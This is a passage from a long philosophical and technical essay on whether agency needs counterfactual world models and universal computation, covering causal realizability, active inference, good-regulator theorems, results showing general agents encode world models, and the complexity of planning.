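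The gambler can work this out without ever seeing the table. Half of all gamblers lean towards M1 and half towards M2, so M2's average in the inspectors' experiment mixes the two groups equally:

0.30 = ½ × E(Y_M2|inclined to M1) + ½ × 0.15

The 0.15 comes from watching people who choose to play M2, so the unknown term must be 0.45. Calculating it requires both these observations and the inspectors' data. The resulting rule is to play the machine a that maximises E(Y_a|X = x), where x is the machine the gambler is inclined to play. Bareinboim and his co-authors call this the regret decision criterion.

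The gambler can choose without strict counterfactuals if we give the inclination its own variable, I, separate from the machine actually played. The rule then compares values of E(Y|do(a), I = x), the expected outcome of an intervention for someone who has noticed their own inclination. The example appears to require strict counterfactuals because Y_a and X = x belong to different worlds whenever a and x differ, but the gambler stops before playing, so no action has to be undone. On this description, the gambler needs a model that includes their own impulses, but no higher level of causal knowledge. The example also fits Ortega's rule, since the inclination arises from drink and lights before the gambler deliberates and is therefore evidence about them, while the final choice is not.

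### Which counterfactuals an agent can measure

Experiments can measure some counterfactuals directly. In the casino, for example, an experimenter can stop gamblers on their way to a machine, note which one they were heading for and send them to one chosen at random. Researchers had long assumed that nobody could collect data on counterfactuals directly, because no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them. Raghavan and Bareinboim set out to find every counterfactual that experiments like the casino one could measure.

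"Counterfactual Realizability" assumes one physical limit: a unit, such as a patient or a single round on a slot machine, can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. The paper calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions within this limit would draw samples from it. It gives an algorithm that determines whether a distribution is realizable for any causal diagram and any set of available actions.

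Even within this limit, an experimenter can sometimes give different mechanisms different versions of the same fact. One example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage and may be biased against red cars. A car's colour could influence the ticket directly, or indirectly by changing how people drive around it. To isolate the direct influence, auditors let a blue car drive past and then recolour it red in the video before the system processes it. Other drivers have responded to a blue car while the system receives footage of a red one, so the auditors can measure what the system would have decided about a red car driven exactly as the blue one was.

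By the same reasoning, the woman with the headache could measure aspirin's effect on the days when she wouldn't have taken it, by noting her inclination and then tossing a coin to decide whether to take it. But she can't measure whether Tuesday's headache would have gone by itself, because she took aspirin and can't repeat the same hour without it. To narrow the range between 13% and 48%, she would need further assumptions about how aspirin works. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) have since studied what else can be derived, exactly or within bounds, from the kind of counterfactual data that experimenters can measure.

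These methods can improve decisions. In the bandit problems that Raghavan and Bareinboim analyse, a strategy that uses measurable counterfactuals provably does better than one based on interventions alone. Park and Lee extend this to larger problems and let an agent consider only the counterfactual actions that its equipment can carry out. These methods all depend on catching a natural decision before it takes effect, or on changing the version of it that one mechanism receives. An agent that can do neither can only choose between interventions.

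### Detachment from the present

Researchers in biology and neuroscience have drawn a related boundary without using Pearl's levels. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) uses active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an organism embodies a model of how hidden causes produce its sensations, and it acts to bring about the sensations it expects under that model, including those of the conditions it needs to survive. It does this by keeping its free energy low, where free energy is an upper bound on how improbable its sensations are under the model. The paper compares three imaginary creatures loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*.

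The first agent has a minimal model in which it always expects plentiful food. It swims and tumbles much like the real bacterium, tumbling when the gap between expected and detected food has grown. It can't tell a real decline in food from a brief fluctuation, and it keeps no record of where it has been.

The second creature has an internal clock and a hierarchical model whose higher layers track slower changes. Suppose the water grows colder and thicker every night, so swimming takes more energy. The creature can link the extra effort to a phase of its clock and become less active in the evening, before the water cools. Physiologists call this allostasis, meaning regulation that prepares for a disturbance before it happens. The creature anticipates the night but doesn't consider alternatives, like the timer that starts the heating at nine because frost usually comes at midnight. If the nightly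 pattern changed suddenly, the creature would keep following the old one until its model gradually adjusted.

The third creature has what Corcoran and his co-authors call temporal or counterfactual depth, meaning that its model covers the consequences of actions it hasn't taken. For each course of action π it estimates an expected free energy, which in the usual notation is

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H(P(o|s))]

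and it prefers the course with the lowest value. Q(o|π) is the model's forecast of what the creature would observe under π, and P(o) describes what it prefers to observe. The first term, called risk, measures how far the forecast is from the preference. The second, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observations would still be if the creature knew the hidden state s of the world. Because of the second term, the creature may do something only to find out more. If sunlight dries up patches of food, for example, it can simulate a sunny world and a shady one, work out how risky tumbling would be in each, and look for signs of which world it is in.

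Corcoran and his co-authors hold that cognition begins with this third creature, because only its model is fully detached from what it is sensing now. Friston has used the same feature to distinguish agents, claiming that they differ from other self-maintaining systems in the temporal depth of their models. In Pearl's terms, computing G(π) requires knowledge about interventions, because it involves forecasting what would follow if the creature did π. Corcoran and his co-authors also count reconsidering a past decision as counterfactual processing. That can require strict counterfactuals, but the creature could choose between swimming and tumbling without reconsidering past decisions.

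Their account gives Bach less support than it seems to, because they call all three creatures agents. They exclude only a fourth, which responds to trouble by adjusting its internal state and never acts on its surroundings. In their view, a system that acts to stay alive is already an agent, and comparing futures makes an agent a cogniser. Someone who accepts this should reject premise 2 as a claim about agency but could keep it as a claim about cognition. Bach could reply that by "agent" he means what they call a "cognitive agent", and the disagreement would then be about the word. Both sides hold that comparing untaken actions is a distinct ability and that it requires a model of the actions' consequences.

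It is less clear that this ability has a sharp beginning. Corcoran and colleagues concede that they may be wrong about the boundary and that cognition might emerge gradually as hierarchical models gain layers. A creature with enough clocks and layers could anticipate so much that its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from planning. Its internal model would still differ from a planner's, because it would forecast what is coming, such as nightfall, while a planner's model must also forecast the results of actions the planner then rejects.

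## Whether successful agents must contain a world model

A planner needs a model by definition, but premise 2 would be a much stronger claim if every system that reliably reached its goals had to have one, whatever its internal workings. Since 1970 researchers have proved several theorems of this kind, which differ in how successful the system must be and in what counts as a model.

### The good regulator

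Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two cyberneticists, put their conclusion in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setting, a system can be in various states, a regulator responds to each, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means making its entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ_z P(z) log P(z),

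as small as possible. Suppose the weather outside a house is either mild or cold and the heating is either low or high. Low heating in mild weather and high heating in cold weather both give 20 degrees, while the other combinations give 12 or 28. A regulator that matches the heating to the weather produces 20 degrees every time, so H(Z) = 0.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system. They counted X as a model of Y if there is a structure-preserving map from Y to X. By this definition, if a heating system has one fixed setting for each kind of weather, its settings are a coarse model of the weather.

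This result is weaker than the title suggests. The proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex, as *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out. If two settings both gave 20 degrees in mild weather, a regulator that chose between them at random would do equally well, but its setting would not be a function of the weather. A more serious problem is that the function can be constant. A deep cellar might stay at 12 degrees in all weathers with the heating off, so a heater that is permanently off regulates it perfectly, and its "model" of the weather assigns the same setting to every state. Entropy also does not depend on which outcome occurs, so a regulator that froze the pipes every night would score as well as one that kept the house at 20 degrees.

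Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should always start by building a model. Researchers in artificial life have since built many machines that do their tasks with no apparent model.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including those machines, but they change what "model" means. They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor value, and the agent's internal state changes in response. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the "good set". The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset R that the pair never leaves once in R.

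A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room gains a degree per step with the heating on and loses a degree with it off. The thermostat switches off when it senses 21 degrees and on when it senses 19, and the good set is any temperature from 19 to 21. Starting with the heating on at 19 degrees, the pair goes round a loop:

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

These four combinations make up R. The theorem assigns to each internal state x the belief

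ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R},

which is the set of environment states that can accompany x. Here ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}, so an observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. The beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20, heated it by a degree and then read 21 would conclude that it was at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for 20 or 21. That is vaguer than the evidence allows but consistent with it, and the theorem lets a reasoner forget details.

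Virgo and colleagues show that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The result is so general because the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief under this interpretation never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues place most organisms and robots in between, but they don't offer a way to measure how trivial a model is.

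They also say explicitly that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Bach's claim that a thermostat has no model, because he requires the model to be inside the thermostat. It doesn't help him either, because doorstops meet its condition, so the condition can't distinguish agents from non-agents.

### Agents that adapt to changed surroundings

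Richens and Everitt derive a richer model by requiring more of the agent. Their agent observes some of the variables in its environment, makes a single decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. An experimenter can change the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its value, or choosing at random among several such changes with known probabilities. The agent learns which change has happened but cannot practice in the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is the best possible expected utility minus the agent's own expected utility.

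They assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environmental variables the utility depends on, just as labelling a photograph doesn't change what is in it. They also assume that no single decision is best in every possible environment.

Under these assumptions, the optimal decisions for all such changes almost always determine a complete causal model of everything that influences the utility, including which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but never its average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out decisions with small regret.

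The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a doctor can prescribe an antibiotic, which is worth +3 if the infection is bacterial and −1 if it is viral, while doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability of a bacterial infection, prescribing is better when

3p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/4.

An experimenter who knows these values but not p asks what the doctor would do on a ward where each patient has had all bacteria removed with probability q. A bacterial infection there has probability (1 − q)p. If the doctor stops prescribing when q passes 1/2, then (1 − 1/2)p = 1/4 and p must be 1/2. The experimenter then asks the same questions about a ward where everyone has had a certain vaccine, and the doctor stops at q = 1/6. That gives p = 0.3 for this ward, so the vaccine must cut bacterial infections from 50% of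 patients to 30%. The experimenter can work out this causal effect from the doctor's answers even though each one is only "prescribe" or "don't prescribe".

The conclusion goes further than the assumption that an agent can respond correctly to described interventions. The agent's answers concern one decision, yet they determine how all the variables behind the utility affect one another, including variables that the agent never observes. A critic could still object, with some justification, that the assumption itself nearly grants the agent causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered causal graphs and probabilities from simulated policies and compared the errors at different levels of regret with those of random guessing.

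But the theorem applies poorly to Bach's agents. A heating controller acts in order to change the temperature, which breaks the first assumption. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption, but they have not proved it. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, which no animal can do.

### Agents that take on new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act over many steps in a world whose rules stay the same. These agents have to achieve new goals rather than adapt to new surroundings.

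The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. P_ss′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates P̂_ss′(a) of these probabilities whose errors are within some bound.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals in a fixed order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

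The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned. They prove that anyone who has the policy can calculate estimates with errors of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

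The calculation uses the agent's first action in response to carefully chosen goals. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when pushed, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: step left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than k times in ten pushes. The agent can't influence the door, so it should choose the likelier result. For k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a perfect agent steps right. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it steps left. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always close to ten times the door's true probability, so the experimenter can estimate 0.7 without observing the door.

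A less reliable agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 50%, it could switch at six, seven or eight, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Using more pushes sharpens the estimate, but it also makes the goal deeper, because m pushes take a goal of depth 2m + 1. For the sticky door, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
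|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Greater goal depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 2,001 encodes the door's behaviour about as accurately as an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 201. For rare events, however, the error can exceed the event's probability. If the door fell off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, the maximum error at depth 201 with a 10% failure rate would be 0.0033, over three times the accident's probability, so the agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the standard.

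Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and questioned them with goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents had explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that questioning can recover a model that is known to be there. The claim that agents built in other ways also encode a model depends on the proof.

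To recover one probability, the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals like those with the door, so the agent doesn't have to be able to achieve every conceivable goal. But the agent must be able to take on such goals throughout its world, so the theorem supports premise 2 only for generalists, and doesn't cover a specialist that pursues one distant goal. For example, the timer that starts the heating at nine prevents a cold night hours in advance, but nobody can give it a different task, and its policy contains almost nothing about how the house behaves.

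### Looking one step ahead

The formula gives no useful bound for goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues prove that none exists for agents that only ever have to succeed at the next step. Suppose such an agent has one step to get outside and can push either of two doors. It should push the first door if the doors open 70% and 40% of the time, and also if they open 7% and 4% of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities.

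An observer can't even tell from the agent's choices whether the doors differ. If every action had the same effects, any policy would be optimal, and the probability of a given result could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who sees only the policy can't rule this out, and so can't put any limit on any of the probabilities.

This theorem is the best mathematical support for Bach's contrast between a thermostat and an agent. A system must know the dynamics of its world to succeed at long chains of goals, but not if it only has to achieve the right result at the next step. The theorem's dividing line, between one step and several, is roughly the same as Bach's.

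The theorem guarantees a model that is only partly causal. Suppose the state of a room includes both its temperature and the reading on a thermometer. The transition probabilities specify how both will change if the heating comes on, but not whether the air warms the thermometer or the thermometer warms the air, because either arrangement could produce the same probabilities. An agent that can only switch the heating on or off doesn't need that information. It would need it if someone might hold a lit match under the thermometer, which is the kind of outside change that Richens and Everitt's agent has to handle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more causal knowledge than taking on new goals.

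### Chance and hidden states

Most real agents see only part of the state of their world, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to both kinds of agent in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Random choice limits how unreliable the agent can be. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between left and right would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate for every k, and its behaviour would have nothing to do with the door. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below 50%. Such an agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large, and the experimenter looks for the k at which its preference changes sides. With m pushes, the error is at most

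√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For the sticky door, 100 pushes and a failure rate of 10%, this gives 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Surprisingly, the same bound extends to hidden states, where the agent has only imperfect observations, and even to a world where every state looks identical. It holds because the goals still refer to the real states and have no time limit. A blindfolded agent that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the door ten times. The only choice that matters is the first step, left or right, and to get it right the agent must encode the door's probability. It doesn't need to be able to find the door or tell when it has finished. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result would fail if the goals referred to observations, since an agent in a world where everything looks the same could then be optimal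 without knowing anything about that world. A time penalty might also make the theorem false. Animals have to find food before they starve and judge their success by what they sense, so we can learn little about them from this part of the extension.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise and can see the state. The experimenter can ask it to choose between the door sticking once and the door opening several times in a row. For the 70% door, the probability is 0.343 for three openings in a row, 0.3 for sticking once, and 0.240 for four openings in a row. A perfect agent would therefore choose three openings over one sticking, and one sticking over four openings. Those two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.682 and 0.725.

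### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a limited length, and the machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and produces the next line. Block argued that it could pass for an intelligent speaker while being no more intelligent than a toaster.

A similar table could list the action that a perfect planner would take for every history and every goal. It would satisfy all the assumptions made by Richens and colleagues. The theorem therefore allows for such a table, and implies that it contains a world model in the sense that someone inspecting it could derive an accurate model of how the world behaves.

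One reply is that the table would be too large to build. Cifuentes calculates how fast the number of goals grows with depth. In the experimental world, which has 20 states and 5 actions, there are roughly 2^600 (about 10^180) goals of depth three with only two alternatives. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. A physical system that handled so many goals would have to compress its policy drastically, and the obvious way is to store the dynamics once and work out each action when needed. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to use models, but not a proof, since other kinds of compression may exist.

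The reply also shows that extracting a model proves little. Questioning an agent about every transition in that world, with ten pushes each, would take around 20,000 answers. These would fit in a small file, and the model could be extracted from the file as easily as from the agent, even though the file doesn't plan anything. Whoever filled in the file needed to know the world or to have questioned something that did.

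### Robots, governors and trial and error

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. His robots got around without a central map, using layers of simple connections between sensors and motors. One layer, for example, steered the robot away from obstacles, and another made it wander. Such a robot doesn't need to remember where a chair is, because its sensors can detect the chair.

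Virgo and colleagues would credit such a robot with a model, possibly a trivial one. The theorem about new goals doesn't apply to the robot, because it does a few fixed things and can't take instructions. But Brooks also hoped that all intelligent behaviour could arise in this way, and the theorem is relevant to that hope. A robot can look at a chair, but it can't observe the result of an action it hasn't taken, and the agents in the theorem have to choose well the first time. If a robot could try everything repeatedly, it could use the world in place of a model and learn from its mistakes. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals came under pressure to encode their world's dynamics when repeated attempts were too dangerous. Dennett's Popperian creatures have an advantage over Skinnerian ones for the same reason.

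Tim van Gelder, a philosopher, made a related case in 1995 with the governor of a steam engine. An engineer could control the engine's speed with a device that measures it, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. James Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms, which swing outwards as it speeds up and narrow the valve through a linkage. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω the speed of the engine, then

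d²θ/dt² = (cω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where c depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The speed changes the angle while the angle is changing the speed. Van Gelder argued that this mutual influence is too close for the angle to count as a representation of the speed, and he offered the governor as a better picture of cognition than the computer.

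An observer could still assign beliefs to the governor, as with the thermostat. But Bach can accept van Gelder's description of the governor, because he doesn't count a controller with a single setpoint as an agent. The theorem about new goals matters for van Gelder's larger claim. If a mind were a dynamical system like the governor and could also achieve long chains of unfamiliar goals, its policy would have to encode the transition probabilities of its world. The proof doesn't depend on symbols or calculation, so springs and levers could do the encoding, and the theorem doesn't show that van Gelder was wrong about what minds are made of.

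Model-free reinforcement learning is the most practical challenge. In a common version, called Q-learning, a program keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward and arriving in state s′, it updates the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[reward + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much it discounts later rewards. The max is the highest score of any action b in the new state. The program never estimates where an action leads, but with enough practice it can choose actions whose rewards come only many steps later, because repeated updates pass the value of a distant reward back to the scores of earlier actions.

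For a program trained on one reward, this is a counterexample to the idea that far-sighted behaviour needs a model of the world's dynamics. The same actions would be best in many different worlds, so nobody could work out the transition probabilities from the program's policy. But its scores give little guidance on what to do when the goal changes. If engineers used trial and error to train a program that could achieve a wide range of goals, the theorem would apply, and the program's policy would encode the dynamics. "Model-free" describes how engineers train a system, so a model-free system may still contain a model. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that some model-free systems do learn implicit models, though how far this holds for today's AI systems is a separate question.

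### Extracting a model and consulting one

Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method also recovers the true behaviour of the world, to within the error bound, rather than the agent's own model of it. If they instead assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to some internal model, the same questions recover that model, but its existence is then assumed rather than proved.

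The difference between encoding a model and consulting one appears when someone modifies the system. The heating controller that plans ahead stores the floors' warm-up time, which is three hours. If an engineer changes this figure to five, the controller will start at seven in the evening instead of nine, and every other plan that involves the floors will change too. A table with the same policy has no entry for the warm-up time, so the engineer would have to rewrite every affected line, and could rewrite one without changing the others.

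Researchers run similar tests on neural networks. They find internal activity that seems to represent a fact about the world, alter that activity, and check whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to prove a model exists can be circular, because a system that responds consistently to such changes must already have something like a causal model. The test is more useful for checking whether a system's choices depend on a model that researchers have already located.

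Bach's argument requires the agent to consult its model, but a table that encodes the results of past comparisons makes no comparisons itself. The theorems support only the weaker conclusion that a sufficiently general agent must encode how its world behaves. An observer can distinguish the heating planner from the timer by setting a new goal, but would have to look inside to distinguish the planner from a complete table of its actions, because the two would act identically whatever the goal.

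## Whether planning needs a universal computer

Premise 3 is the claim that building counterfactual world models requires universal computation. Whether this is true depends partly on what "universal" means, because people use the word for at least four different abilities.

### Four kinds of universality

Strict universality requires unlimited memory, like the endless tape of Turing's imaginary machine. All physical memory is finite, so if premise 3 required strict universality, there would be no agents.

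A laptop is programmable up to a memory limit. It stores a description of a procedure, and a fixed mechanism reads the description and carries it out, so the laptop can run any program that fits in its memory. With more memory, it could run more programs. A basic pocket calculator also has some memory, but adding more wouldn't let it play chess, because nothing in it reads instructions.

Universal approximation is a property of neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with a single layer of units between input and output can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, given enough units. But each function may need a different network, whereas a programmable computer is one machine that can do many jobs. A network of this simple kind also has no memory and always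 gives the same output for the same input. It can therefore imitate a very complicated reflex, but Bach contrasts agents with systems that have only reflexes. (Language models, which read back the text they have written, are a harder case.)

The idea of explanatory universality comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He doesn't think other animals have this ability. If agency required it, cells would not be agents, but Bach counts them as agents.

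The argument therefore requires programmability. Premise 3 would then mean that an agent must be able to store a description of whatever it has to model, up to some memory limit, and run that description to predict what would happen.

### A planner with three bytes of memory

We can test this on a very small world. A room can have any of 11 temperatures, the whole degrees from 15 to 25. At each step, a controller sends the heater the command "on" or "off", which takes effect one step later. The room gains a degree when the heater runs and loses a degree when it doesn't, but never leaves this range. Predicting the next temperature requires the current temperature and the pending command, so there are 11 × 2 = 22 states. The target is 20 degrees.

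A thermostat that sends "on" below 20 degrees and "off" otherwise does badly in this room because its rule doesn't take the waiting command into account. If the room is at 20 and an "off" is waiting, the thermostat sends another "off", and the room falls to 19 and then 18 before any heating starts. The temperature repeats the cycle 20, 19, 18, 19, 20, 21, with an average error of 5/6 of a degree.

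A planner in the same position can look three commands ahead. Each command is either "on" or "off", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. The next temperature will be 19 whatever the planner does, and the three temperatures after that depend on the plan.

| Commands | Temperatures that follow | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 20, 21, 22 | 3 |
| on, on, off | 20, 21, 20 | 1 |
| on, off, on | 20, 19, 20 | 1 |
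| on, off, off | 20, 19, 18 | 3 |
| off, on, on | 18, 19, 20 | 3 |
| off, on, off | 18, 19, 18 | 5 |
| off, off, on | 18, 17, 18 | 7 |
| off, off, off | 18, 17, 16 | 9 |

Both of the best plans begin with "on", so the planner starts heating even though the room is at its target. It compares the plans again at every step. If it breaks ties in favour of "off", the room alternates between 19 and 20 degrees, with an average error of half a degree. No controller can do better in the long run, because the temperature changes at every step and so can be exactly 20 at most half the time.

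This planner needs only 24 bits of memory. It has to hold the actual state of the room (5 bits), the plan it is considering (3), the imagined state of the room (5), its place in the plan (2), the plan's error so far (4), the lowest error it has found (4) and the first command of the best plan (1). A fixed circuit can do the adding and comparing, so the planner is a finite automaton with at most 2^24 (about 17 million) internal states.

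The circuit contains a model of how commands change the temperature. It runs the model on commands it hasn't sent, compares the results and acts on the comparison. An engineer who altered the model would alter the choices that depend on it, so the circuit isn't a table of stored answers. But it isn't programmable, and more memory wouldn't make it so. Planning as such therefore doesn't need universal computation in any of the four senses.

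A defender of premise 3 can reply, as with the heating controller that prepared for frost, that an engineer built the model. But the circuit could do some of the building. If the delay might be one, two or three steps, a slightly larger circuit could predict each temperature under all three assumptions, count the mistakes, and plan with the assumption that had produced the fewest. It still could not discover that somebody had opened a window unless its designer had included open windows among the possibilities. The defender can therefore still make a narrower claim, that an agent must be able to build models that nobody listed for it in advance.

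### How planning gets harder

Planning in the room is easy because the room has few states and the controller can see which one it is in. Planning is still manageable if actions have random effects, as long as the agent knows the probabilities and always sees the state. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that these problems are among the hardest solvable in polynomial time, which implies that splitting the work among many processors would probably not help much. Splitting the work does help a great deal if the actions have no random effects.

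These results assume that the problem comes with a complete list of states. Such lists soon get too long, since a building with 30 switches has more than a billion combinations of switch positions. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that planners can describe such worlds more concisely, using variables for the states and rules for what each action requires and changes. Even with a concise description, solving the problem may take an enormous number of steps.

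*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes how hard planning is with descriptions of this kind. In the STRIPS format, a state specifies which of a fixed set of conditions are true. An operator represents an action and has preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it and postconditions that hold afterwards. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these.

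Part of Bylander's proof shows why limited memory is enough. With 100 conditions there are 2^100 states, and the shortest plan might have too many steps to write down. But a solver can try each state as a halfway point, checking whether one plan leads from the start to that state and another leads from there to the goal, each with at most half the steps. It can then split each half in the same way. After about 100 splits, it only has to check whether a single operator leads from one state to another. At any moment, the solver has to store only about 100 halfway points of 100 bits each, so a few kilobytes are enough and it never needs an endless tape, though the search would take an absurdly long time.

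The other part of the proof gives premise 3 some formal support. Bylander showed how to turn a Turing machine with a limited tape into a planning problem. *Computational Complexity of Planning*, a set of lecture slides by Helmert and Röger (2025), gives one version. Some conditions record which symbol is on each square, while others record where the head is and which internal state the machine is in. Operators correspond to the machine's rules, and the goal is for the machine to reach its accepting state, so a plan exists if and only if the machine reaches that state. Anyone with a planner that can solve every problem in this format can therefore write a program as a list of operators and use the planner as a computer, up to its memory limit, even if its designer didn't intend this.

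This kind of generality doesn't require complex actions, since Bylander's result still holds if each operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Planning becomes easy only under severe restrictions, such as when operators have no preconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that it is still unknown whether planning is NP-complete when operators have one precondition and one effect. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check but may be slow to find.

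The result applies only to planners that can solve every problem in the format. The circuit in the room solves just one, and animals are not fully general planners either. Bylander remarks that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so real planners must stick to easy cases or accept imperfect plans. A programmable brain would have the same limits on time.

Some planning problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for agents that have only probabilistic information about the state of the world and no fixed time limit. One such problem is to decide whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. It is undecidable even in the simplest case, where the agent sees nothing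 and can only follow a fixed sequence of actions. A computer could try longer and longer sequences, and would eventually find one that was good enough if it existed. If none existed, the computer might search forever, because it could not rule out that a longer sequence would be good enough.

Even a universal computer can't solve such problems, so their difficulty is no evidence that agents need one. They are also this hard only when there is no deadline. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning with partly hidden states and a deadline is PSPACE-complete, so memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem is enough. The difficulty also depends on the exact question. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) proves that an algorithm can decide, for ordinary problems with hidden states, whether any policy can reach a goal state.

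David Chapman had earlier proved that planning is undecidable in the format of his program TWEAK. Bylander reports that Erol and colleagues later showed that this result also depends on infinity, since it holds only if there are infinitely many constants (names for objects). Animals and robots deal with finitely many objects and have limited time to plan.

### Deliberation as a random walk

Projective simulation, in which an agent deliberates by wandering through its memories, tests premise 3 more realistically than the room does. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (Briegel, 2011) suggests that we "abandon the picture of the brain as a computer" and think of a memory that grows as the agent interacts with the world. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) works out the mathematics for "finite agents, acting in a finite world".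 Everything such an agent can perceive, do or remember comes from a finite list.

They illustrate the design with a robot that guards a wall with several doors. An attacker shows an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right. The robot doesn't know what the arrows mean, but it has to reach the correct door first. Its memory contains a short episode, or clip, for each arrow and each move. A connection from arrow s to move a has a weight h(s, a), which starts at 1, and the robot's thoughts pass from s to a with probability

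p(a|s) = h(s, a) / Σ_b h(s, b),

where b runs over all the moves. Each success adds 1 to the weight of the connection that the robot used. At every step, each weight also loses a fraction γ of whatever it has above 1, so the robot gradually forgets.

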